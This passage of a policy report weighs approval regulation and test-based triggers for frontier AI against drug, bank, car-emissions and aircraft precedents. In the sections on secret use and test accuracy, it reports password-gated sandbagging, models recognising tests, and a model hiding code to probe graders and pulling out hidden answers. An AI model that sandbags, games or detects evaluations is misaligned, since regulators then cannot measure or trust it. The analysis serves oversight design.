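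Theft before release is also a bigger worry with AI models than with medicines. Hardly anyone would steal a drug that failed its trials in order to use it, but an AI model that fails its safety tests may be its developer's most capable. Like Anderljung and colleagues, Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some models should need approval before a large training run or a major modification, though the regulator would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

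The leading AI developers were easy to name in 2024, but outsiders knew far less about them than about banks or drug makers, partly because nobody had regulated them. A regulated company usually has a compliance department, which keeps records and helps the company and the agency understand each other. OpenAI and Anthropic had already set up positions or teams to document how they assess catastrophic risks. A start-up that modifies someone else's model is less likely to have the money for such staff.

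The business that offers a model to the public often didn't build it. It may remove a filter or add a new use, yet lack the expertise and inside information to test the result. In medicine, professional standards and the threat of lawsuits restrain how people use a drug after approval. Drug regulation also has a "sponsor", the company that files the application and is responsible for the drug whether or not it discovered the molecule. An AI law could name a sponsor too, but making Marlow the sponsor wouldn't let it control what other people do with a model's weights once it has published them.

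### Observability: measuring danger and seeing the tests

Even if the product were well defined, measuring how dangerous it is would still be a problem. Under Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list possible events but can't assign probabilities to them.

Suppose a drug damages the livers of 10 of the 5,000 patients in a trial. The best estimate of the risk is one in 500, and the agency can weigh that against the drug's benefits. Marlow's regulator wants to know the chance that someone will use the model within a year to shut down hospitals across the country, at a cost of $100 billion. It can describe the event, but it doesn't have 5,000 earlier releases in which to count such attacks. One expert puts the chance at one in 100 and another at one in 10,000, and no trial can show which is right. The expected loss is $1 billion by the first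 estimate and $10 million by the second, so a delay that removed the risk at a cost of $500 million would be justified only under the first.

A fixed trigger only moves this problem to the people who set the trigger. Marlow's examiners can count networks without estimating any probabilities, but whoever chose a limit of ten, rather than three or thirty, needed some view of how success on practice networks relates to damage in real ones.

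Carpenter and Ezell think AI may pose an even harder problem, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. Some possible harms are hard even to imagine, so nobody can list them all. A regulator may then believe that nothing worse than the worst event on record can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

Carpenter's draft shows what is missing with a simple formula from insurance. The total harm up to time t is

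X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one of them. An insurer that covers storms has records of both. If it expects three storms a year at an average cost of $2 billion, it expects to pay $6 billion. For a catastrophe caused by AI, there is no comparable record of how often it happens or what it costs.

He adds that statistical work depends on harms that analysts can separate and count. Analysts can add the chances of two events to get the chance that either happens only if the two can't happen together. Doctors can count cases of liver damage by examining patients one at a time. But an AI-assisted attack on a power grid might also close hospitals, and an analyst who added up "grid attacks" and "hospital closures" would count the same attack twice. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, because statisticians can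 divide overlapping events into separate ones. They still need an agreed list of events and some observations of each, however, and for AI catastrophes they have neither.

Carpenter suggests that people and AI systems should describe in detail harms that haven't happened yet, which he calls "speculative pathology". They would ask, for instance, when an AI system might take over a power grid or seize existing weapons, and what range of damage could result. Military academies already do something similar in war games. This could give a regulator a better list of dangers, but not their probabilities. Carpenter also warns that one imagined catastrophe shouldn't automatically lead to the strictest possible rule, and he says each scenario should include how people would probably respond.

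A related weakness of red-teaming is that testers mostly look for problems they have already thought of, as regulators do when they stress-test banks. Carpenter and Ezell would combine red-teaming with other methods, such as studying a model's internal workings.

A regulator may also know less than the company's own engineers. A diagram in the paper compares a fully informed regulator with four cases of incomplete information. With Marlow as the example, the four are:

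- Marlow runs three sets of tests and the regulator sees only two.
- The regulator sees every test, but the tests miss a danger. The forty practice networks might not include the kind that the model attacks best.
- The regulator reviews the original model, but someone modifies it afterwards and doesn't submit the new version.
- A laboratory that the regulator has never heard of trains a similar model and doesn't apply for approval.

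Inspections could help in the first case, a duty to resubmit altered models in the third, and a way to detect large training runs in the fourth. Stronger powers wouldn't help in the second case, where the regulator has a complete file and approves a dangerous model in good faith.

Inspections need staff and records. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. AI developers are often reluctant to share information about their models, and they may not have recorded the details of their internal tests. Drug makers also leave many required post-approval studies unfinished.

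### Enforceability: stopping unapproved models

To enforce a veto, the regulator must be able to detect and punish a company that ignores it. Carpenter compares this with the licensing of barbers, which relies on state and local police. Medicine can rely on the police too, but insurers also enforce the rules in effect when they decline to pay for unlisted treatments. AI has no obvious counterpart to the insurer, so a customer can pay for an unapproved model as easily as for an approved one.

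Data centre owners may notice undeclared frontier training because it uses so much computing power. Carpenter also thinks that regulators could draw on what developers know about each other, since many drug companies already track their competitors. A rival has the skill to recognise an undeclared model and a reason to report it, but also a reason to make false accusations.

Developers in other countries are a larger problem for AI than for medicines because the harm can spread across borders. Countries would therefore need to agree on at least some minimum rules, but any country with lax rules might attract laboratories. Carpenter and Ezell give one historical reason to think standards might not fall. European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American ones.

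### The conclusion and its limits

According to Carpenter and Ezell, one of the two greatest obstacles to applying approval regulation to AI is the difficulty of enforcing rigorous testing requirements and restrictions on development and deployment. The other, which they call "perhaps most important", is that approval regulation relies on large samples and well-defined risks, while AI evaluation has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

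Carpenter and Ezell say these obstacles do not prove that approval regulation of AI is impossible. Whether AI meets the conditions is a question of fact, and the answer could change as the industry and its rules develop. Their second obstacle concerns catastrophes specifically, so it is a much weaker objection to testing a driving system, whose accidents people can count.

Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first. American drug law began in 1906 by giving regulators the power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, and they gained the power to veto new drugs a generation later. Requiring companies to register frontier models might likewise help a regulator learn how to define a model and what evidence companies can produce. It would also reveal some illegal development. Carpenter notes that even an incomplete count of violations is useful because it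 gives the regulator a minimum for the true number.

Another possible lesson from drug regulation is the use of surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. For a cancer drug, the FDA may accept evidence about tumour growth without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Carpenter asks whether jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, could provide a similar early measure of extreme risk from AI. Such a measure would be hard to check because there are no later outcomes to compare it with. For cancer drugs, researchers can compare tumour growth with later deaths, and they still disagree about how well some of these measurements work.

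Carpenter's draft also argues that governments could reverse a bad AI rule more easily than a bad drug rule, because companies, professions and agencies haven't yet spent decades adapting to one system. The published paper leaves this argument out.

Carpenter and Ezell concede that gradual learning has a serious drawback. The most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape, so preventing them may call for stricter rules from the start. Congress first required evidence of drug safety only after a poisonous medicine had killed people, and a government that takes the same path with AI risks a first disaster too large to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell don't say how to weigh that risk against the drawbacks of imposing strict rules before the tests are good enough, so their advice is incomplete for the risks that prompted the proposals.

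### A detailed scheme for approval

*Certified Safe* cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper but is more optimistic about approval regulation. It argues that frontier AI suits this approach because developers all build models in similar stages, and a regulator can place a checkpoint at the end of each. Its scheme follows the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft.

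Before training, Marlow would forecast its model's capabilities at several points in the run, with a margin of error for each. It would also describe its safety measures and the security of its data centres. If the model turned out much more capable than forecast, Marlow might have to strengthen both. If the model matched the world's best a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further, the regulator could pause the run. The regulator could check the model against the forecasts even when nobody can explain why it behaves as it does.

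The scheme bases its release requirements on those for aircraft, which can be extremely specific. One requires a two-engine plane to still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. Unusual designs receive extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For AI, the regulator would have full access to the finished model and repeat a sample of the company's experiments without saying in advance which ones. If the company then changed the model, it would have to repeat a large share of the tests.

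These rules would do much to identify the product and make testing visible. *Certified Safe* also grades the obstacles that remain. It calls an obstacle shallow if it is fairly easy to overcome, deep if approval can't succeed without much more work on it, and blurry if nobody can yet tell which it is. The table matches the main grades with Carpenter and Ezell's conditions.

| Condition | Remaining obstacle | Grade |
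|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous | Deep |
| Identifiable firms and a manageable industry | Many more companies enter | Shallow |
| Tests that measure risk | Estimating the size and likelihood of harm | Blurry |
| Tests that measure risk | Writing a complete list of requirements | Deep |
| Tests that measure risk | Showing that a model meets each requirement | Deep |
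| Visible testing | Companies report false results | Blurry |
| Visible development | Companies train a model in secret | Shallow |
| Visible development | Companies use an unapproved model in secret, or pass it off as the approved one | Deep |

Secret use is harder to detect than secret training. Marlow could copy a model as soon as a supervised training run ended and let its engineers use the copy. It could also train a model to perform below its ability unless the user enters a password, then show the regulator only the weaker performance. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting employees who report such conduct.

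The scheme doesn't solve the problem of measuring danger. Every requirement must have a reliable test, and the requirements together must be enough to establish that the model is ready for release. Aviation can come close to meeting both conditions, but with frontier AI they conflict. The list is incomplete if the regulator leaves out the dangers that nobody can test for, but the company can't prove that it meets the list if the regulator includes them.

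*Certified Safe* proposes no list of its own and warns that a very specific one could give an illusion of safety. It suggests that early versions might rely more on broad principles, which a company would meet by combining several kinds of evidence into a written argument. Approval would then depend heavily on the examiners' judgement, as in the safety review that Gary Marcus proposed in 2023, and a company would find it harder to know in advance what would satisfy them.

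### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, have proposed regulating the company instead of each model. The law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether the version Marlow retrained in April was a new product, because they would supervise Marlow either way.

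This fits the second condition well and avoids much of the difficulty with the first. It could also make testing and development easier to see, because inspectors would look at how Marlow runs its tests, who has the authority to stop a release and which unreleased models its staff use. Bank supervision shows that a government can watch companies this closely if it pays for enough examiners.

But a customer that modifies Marlow's model might spend too little to fall under the law, and inspectors can't visit a laboratory they don't know about. What the regulator would veto is also less clear. Carpenter knew of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a financial product is released. If the regulator could act only against the whole company, a suspension might shut down all of Marlow's products because of one dangerous model. Marlow would know that a regulator would hesitate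 to do that. If the regulator could instead hold back a single model, the law would again have to define which versions the order covers. Closer supervision of Marlow also wouldn't establish how much danger a score of fourteen represents.

### When only a few companies can afford frontier training

Another reply to the paper is that only a few companies can afford frontier training. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the most capable models cost over $100 million each to train, and projected that one would cost $1 billion by 2027. Carpenter and Ezell accept much of this reply. They suspect that approval regulation may need an oligopoly, an industry with only a few large companies, but say that nobody has proved this. High costs would help satisfy the conditions on identifiable firms, visible development and industry structure.

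The high cost applies mainly to reaching the frontier first. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By late 2023, Mistral-7B, with only 7 billion parameters, outperformed it on a widely used multiple-choice test. Fine-tuning an existing model can cost even less. A dangerous ability that first appears in three or four laboratories may therefore be within reach of many smaller ones a few years later. The regulator could lower the compute threshold to cover them but would then have many more companies to watch.

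A regulator also has few cases to learn from when an industry has few companies. Suppose that five companies each release two frontier models a year, that every model passes its tests, and that one in fifty of these models will cause a serious disaster. After three years the regulator has approved thirty models. The chance that none of them has caused a disaster is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the regulator could learn very little from a clean record about whether its tests work.

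## Drug trials, bank stress tests, car emissions and aircraft certification

Governments have tied legal consequences to test results in other industries for decades. Some of these arrangements have failed publicly, and investigators have worked out why.

### Drugs before and after approval

A drug company runs and pays for its own trials while the FDA monitors them, and a bad result is expensive. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, 2014) examined 302 first applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. For those approved on a later attempt, the median delay after the first refusal was 435 days, much longer than Marlow's eleven weeks. Companies still complete these trials because they can't sell the drug without them.

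The agency can also require studies after a drug goes on sale, for instance to investigate a suspected side effect or to test the drug in children. Companies are much slower to finish these. By 2013, they had fulfilled 26 (31%) of the 85 follow-up studies they took on for drugs the FDA approved in 2008 (Moore and Furberg, 2014, *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*).

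More recent figures are similar. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024, companies had fulfilled 112 of the 316 studies that the agency required in 2018, or 35%. Another 75 were behind schedule and 65 were on schedule. The agency had dropped the remaining 64, in some cases because the study was no longer feasible. Excluding those, the share fulfilled is 44%. Companies must also send the FDA a yearly progress report for each drug with an open study, and the agency did not receive 101 of the 750 reports due in 2024 that year.

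One study, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found a much better record. Companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials (86%) for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. But the FDA has required about 300 follow-up studies a year since 2018, so the study covered only a small share of them. It also counted a trial as complete when it ended, whereas the FDA counts a requirement as fulfilled only after receiving and accepting the final report.

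Once a drug is on sale, finishing a trial costs the company money and may end the drug's sales. The FDA can fine a company for a late safety study, but the statute caps the fine at $10 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation.

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, provided that a later trial confirms the benefit. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, found 104 approvals whose confirmatory trials were incomplete. In 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date, and in four of those the delay ran from five to nearly twelve years. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs involved, an average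 of about $250 million a year for each drug.

These delays came to light because the FDA keeps a public list of the studies and outsiders counted them. Congress then passed a law that, as RAPS reported, lets the agency make sure a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves a drug and requires progress reports every six months. According to a later inspector general report quoted by Pharmacy Times (2025), the FDA still has difficulty withdrawing a drug even when its confirmatory trial fails. By then, patients are taking it and doctors are used to prescribing it. The AI Now Institute likewise concludes that a regulator's power is greatest just before a product enters the market and drops significantly afterwards.

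### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A stress test estimates how much a financial company would lose if conditions turned bad. From 2002 the United States applied one every quarter to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans by 2008. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade designing the test. A company that did badly would have to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

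Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. In 2002, Fannie Mae published a paper by prominent economists that put the risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" for companies that met the standard. On 6 September 2008, the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. Three assumptions did the damage:

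- **House prices.** The test copied what had happened to prices in Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and later fell 11% from their peak. In the real crisis they fell 18%, and the fall began at once, when many loans were new and most likely to default.
- **Borrowers.** OFHEO estimated the chance of default from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimate. On data from before 2000, people who had borrowed over 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed under 60%. By the end of 2008 they were sixteen times as likely.
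- **New loans.** The test covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so earlier tests had left them out.

At the end of 2007 the two-year default rate was about 2%, but OFHEO's model predicted 0.5% even when Frame and colleagues gave it actual house prices. Updating the model's estimates every quarter would have shown a capital shortage in late 2007, three quarters earlier than the original estimates did. Also adding more borrower data and using the actual fall in prices as the scenario would have moved the warning to the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse. Frame and colleagues object more to the scenario's assumption that prices would rise first than to its mildness. They don't consider a mild scenario a flaw in itself, because a test harsh enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it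 saved.

OFHEO had little freedom to repair the test. The law required the test to be specific enough for anyone with the data to apply, so OFHEO published every equation and number, and the companies could see exactly which risks the test left out. To make a material change, OFHEO had to propose it publicly and take comments. Khan recommends this procedure as a protection against capture, but here it helped keep the test from changing.

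The regulator was also weak by design. It couldn't set minimum capital levels, wind up a failed company or bring a lawsuit on its own behalf. Congress had to approve its budget every year, and the 2005 budget withheld money until the regulator's director, who had investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, was replaced. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

Bank supervisors have more authority and resources than OFHEO had. They can set capital levels themselves, and they can draw on the tens of thousands of examiners and the detailed quarterly figures that Carpenter and Ezell describe. OFHEO had records of the companies' individual loans and used them to build its model, but it lacked the money and authority to keep using them, so data alone doesn't explain the difference.

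In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with an agency that had stronger powers over capital and could wind up either company. In 2009 supervisors tested the 19 largest American banking companies, and investors largely believed the results. One reason was that the Treasury stood ready to supply capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise the money privately, so supervisors could report a bad result without causing the failure they were warning about. The Federal Reserve then made the tests annual.

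### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Car makers test their own vehicles for pollution before sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of the tests. A model can't go on sale in the United States without the agency's certificate. Volkswagen admitted in its criminal case that its staff wrote software to recognise the test after realising in the 2000s that they couldn't build a diesel engine that met the new American limit on nitrogen oxides and still appealed to buyers.

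The laboratory test runs a car on rollers in a set pattern. According to the EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and then switched the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Even an honest laboratory couldn't have discovered this by repeating the test.

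Researchers outside the regulatory system discovered the excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests on rollers at California's air regulator. The researchers published their results in May 2014, about five years after the first of these cars went on sale.

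Volkswagen spent the next year blaming technical faults, and recalled cars for a repair that California's regulator found did not solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear that they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators already had strong evidence about cars on the road, but according to the EPA's notice, the threat to next year's sales produced the admission. The drug figures support the same conclusion.

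The software was in about 590,000 vehicles in the United States and 11 million worldwide. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in U.S. criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars and reduce pollution. But for years Volkswagen had good reason to think nobody would discover the software.

Within days of the notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would also test cars under unspecified conditions that they might encounter in normal use. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. A European Parliament inquiry concluded that year that European authorities had known since the mid-2000s that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. For a decade, no rule required anyone to act on that information.

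### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but the agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. The transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's authorised staff, and had delegated 79 by November 2016.

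The aircraft had new software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased the maximum angle by which MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not known about it.

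A bad finding would have cost Boeing money, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The company didn't pass the result to the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew of it. In a 2016 survey of these authorised employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

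The failure came to light when a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for twenty months. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency.

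Investigators disagreed about how much of this to blame on delegation. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation judged the delegation system sound in January 2020 and warned that removing it would strain the FAA. The House committee's majority found that the system had given Boeing too much control. A 2019 review by an international panel of aviation authorities fits the evidence better than either. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. An agency can safely delegate a lot of work if it understands what it is delegating, but the FAA had not kept up with a design that was still changing.

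Congress kept delegation but put conditions on it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, supervisors may not interfere with the authorised staff, and the agency must review critical design features, including assumptions about how pilots react, before delegating their certification.

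### What a designer of AI tests can take from them

Each of these failures has a plausible counterpart in Marlow's case.

| Design | What happened elsewhere | The counterpart at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| The study is due after release | Drug companies finish late or not at all | Marlow releases on 1 March and promises the network test by autumn |
| The rules fix every detail of the test | OFHEO used estimates from the 1990s in 2008 | Testers use the same forty networks five years later, after hospitals have replaced their systems |
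| The product can recognise the test | Volkswagen's cars ran clean only on the rollers | The model hides its ability on practice networks and attacks real ones |
| Company staff act for the regulator | FAA engineers missed a change to MCAS | Marlow's testers decide that a change made in February needs no new test |

The problem in the third row can arise with AI even if no engineer is dishonest, because a model may itself behave differently under test. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator repeat a sample of the company's experiments. That catches invented results but not this problem, since a Volkswagen would have passed the EPA's laboratory test however often the agency repeated it. The regulator also has to change the test conditions.

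Changing the conditions is hard to combine with two things a trigger needs, a limit that companies know beforehand and a test that is the same for rivals. The Federal Reserve's method combines them fairly well. It writes a new scenario each year and applies it to all the large banks, so banks tested in the same year face the same conditions but can't prepare for one fixed test. An AI regulator could likewise keep Marlow's limit of ten and replace the networks every year, if it could show that the new ones were about as hard as the old. Banks dislike the uncertainty, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and take comments on its scenarios, which would make its tests more like OFHEO's.

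Delegation is the hardest of the four to avoid. Most people who understand a frontier model work for its developer, and outside auditors may depend on that developer for their income. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator should at least assess the new parts of a system itself and require the developer to report every later change to those parts.

These cases can't tell us how often a new AI regime would fail. Volkswagen and the 737 MAX are famous because they went wrong, and counting famous failures leaves out the cars and aircraft that passed honest tests and deserved to pass. It also leaves out failures that stayed hidden, so the bias runs in both directions. Volkswagen's might have stayed hidden for longer if a small research group had spent its money on something else.

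Follow-up drug studies are the exception, since the FDA counts every study it requires, including those that go well. But its 35% figure is the share of studies that companies had fulfilled, and it doesn't measure how many of the unfinished ones would have shown a drug to be dangerous.

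## Whether AI tests are accurate enough to trigger obligations

A test that carries a legal consequence has to measure the danger named in the rule, give nearly the same result when someone repeats it, and be hard to game. The EPA's laboratory measured exhaust gases accurately, but Volkswagen's cars could detect the test. OFHEO's equations gave consistent results for a milder crisis than the one that occurred. Marlow's score of fourteen justifies a delay only if the forty practice networks resemble real ones, a second team would also have scored the model above ten, and neither the model nor Marlow's engineers can lower the score at will.

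### Missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose that companies submit 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, to a test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. In this invented example, the test classifies 89 of the 100 models correctly. However, it misses 2 dangerous models, and 9 of the 17 models it flags are safe. A fairly accurate test can therefore delay more safe models than dangerous ones.

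If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, it flags 4 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and misses 6 dangerous ones. Companies with safe models lose as much to delays as before, while the public gets half the protection. The regulator might not notice, because it sees only that the number of flagged models has fallen from 17 to 13.

The share of false alarms also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the better test still flags about 10 of the 99 safe ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

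A regulator who moves the threshold will make fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other. Suppose the better test used Marlow's limit of ten networks, and the regulator is considering two other limits.

| Limit | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 networks | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| 10 networks | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 20 networks | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Lowering the limit from ten to five catches one more dangerous model and delays eighteen more safe ones. If each delay costs $500 million, as Marlow's did, stopping that one model costs $9 billion. Raising the limit to twenty saves $3.5 billion but misses three more dangerous models, a saving of about $1.2 billion for each one missed. So ten is the best of these limits if a missed model does between $1.2 billion and $9 billion of damage. For catastrophic risks, the Knightian uncertainty that Carpenter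 and Ezell describe means nobody can estimate that damage with much confidence. A more accurate test would help whatever the damage is, because it can reduce both the number of dangerous models missed and the number of safe ones delayed.

### One model, three measurements

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. A legislator could easily turn this into a trigger, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours.

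In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal how the examiners would check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

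METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways, and the answers were far apart.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict with a 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No extra safeguards |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Extra safeguards |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Extra safeguards |

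METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Its tasks can't reliably measure a time horizon as long as 270 hours, and excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

A law could settle part of the dispute by choosing a scoring method in advance. But the intervals around the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates both include 24 hours, so either method would leave real doubt about whether the model had exceeded the 24-hour threshold. OpenAI could reasonably contest a delay based on the 71-hour estimate, and a critic could reasonably contest a release based on the 11.3-hour one.

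How cheating should be scored also depends on the danger the rule addresses. If the rule concerns a model's ability to do weeks of engineering work, a stolen answer is little evidence of that ability, but if it concerns breaking into computer networks, extracting hidden code from a test environment looks close to the ability the rule is meant to catch. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) makes a similar point about a model that found a test's answer key by using the reasoning the test was supposed to measure.

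METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models and didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. That conclusion may well be right, and a regulator could reasonably rely on expert judgement of this kind. But a fixed trigger is supposed to replace such judgement, and a company couldn't have predicted METR's conclusion from a rule about hours.

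Cheating rates also differ between developers' models. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, built the CheatBench test to measure how often models take forbidden shortcuts. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the rates ran from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Counting cheating as failure could therefore lower some companies' scores much more than others'. One of the test's creators told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating, and METR also believes that a task's wording affects how often models cheat. Two honest teams could therefore get different scores from the same model if they phrased the instructions differently.

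AI models can also often recognise a test, and they may then behave differently than in ordinary use. The twelve models studied in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) would rate a record of a test as more test-like than a record of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Whether the scale stays the same

A model's score can change even when nobody cheats and the model stays the same. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. If a law had set its limit 30% above GPT-5's old score, the revision would have put GPT-5 over the limit months after its release.

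METR's scale also depends on how long the tasks take people, which is uncertain. Few people attempt each task, some fail, and METR has to estimate the time for tasks that nobody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how much this matters. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. A reading of 24 hours could then correspond to anything from about 10 to 55 hours. However, the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart may therefore be much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold, which is what a trigger requires.

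Equal steps along the scale also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Limits of 5 and 25 minutes would catch nearly the same models, so a legislator would gain very little extra warning by choosing the lower one.

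### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The tests so far measure what a model can do by itself, but many rules concern what it enables a person to do. One of the most feared cases is a novice using AI to make a biological weapon. Developers usually test for this with written questions, and models have outscored experts on several such tests. The most direct way to find out whether the models' answers help anyone is to have novices use them in a laboratory.

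*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. One group used only the internet, and the other also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

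The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI help cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

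The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rates they found, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

Other results give some reason for concern. Of the participants with AI, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI was estimated to multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues built that model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still,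 a small benefit fits the evidence better than no benefit.

A trigger based on written tests would probably have flagged the models in this trial, because they showed expert-level knowledge on those tests. A trigger set at a doubling of novices' success would have given no clear result. Even when a model can answer an expert's question correctly, a beginner evidently may not be able to get that answer from it and act on it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

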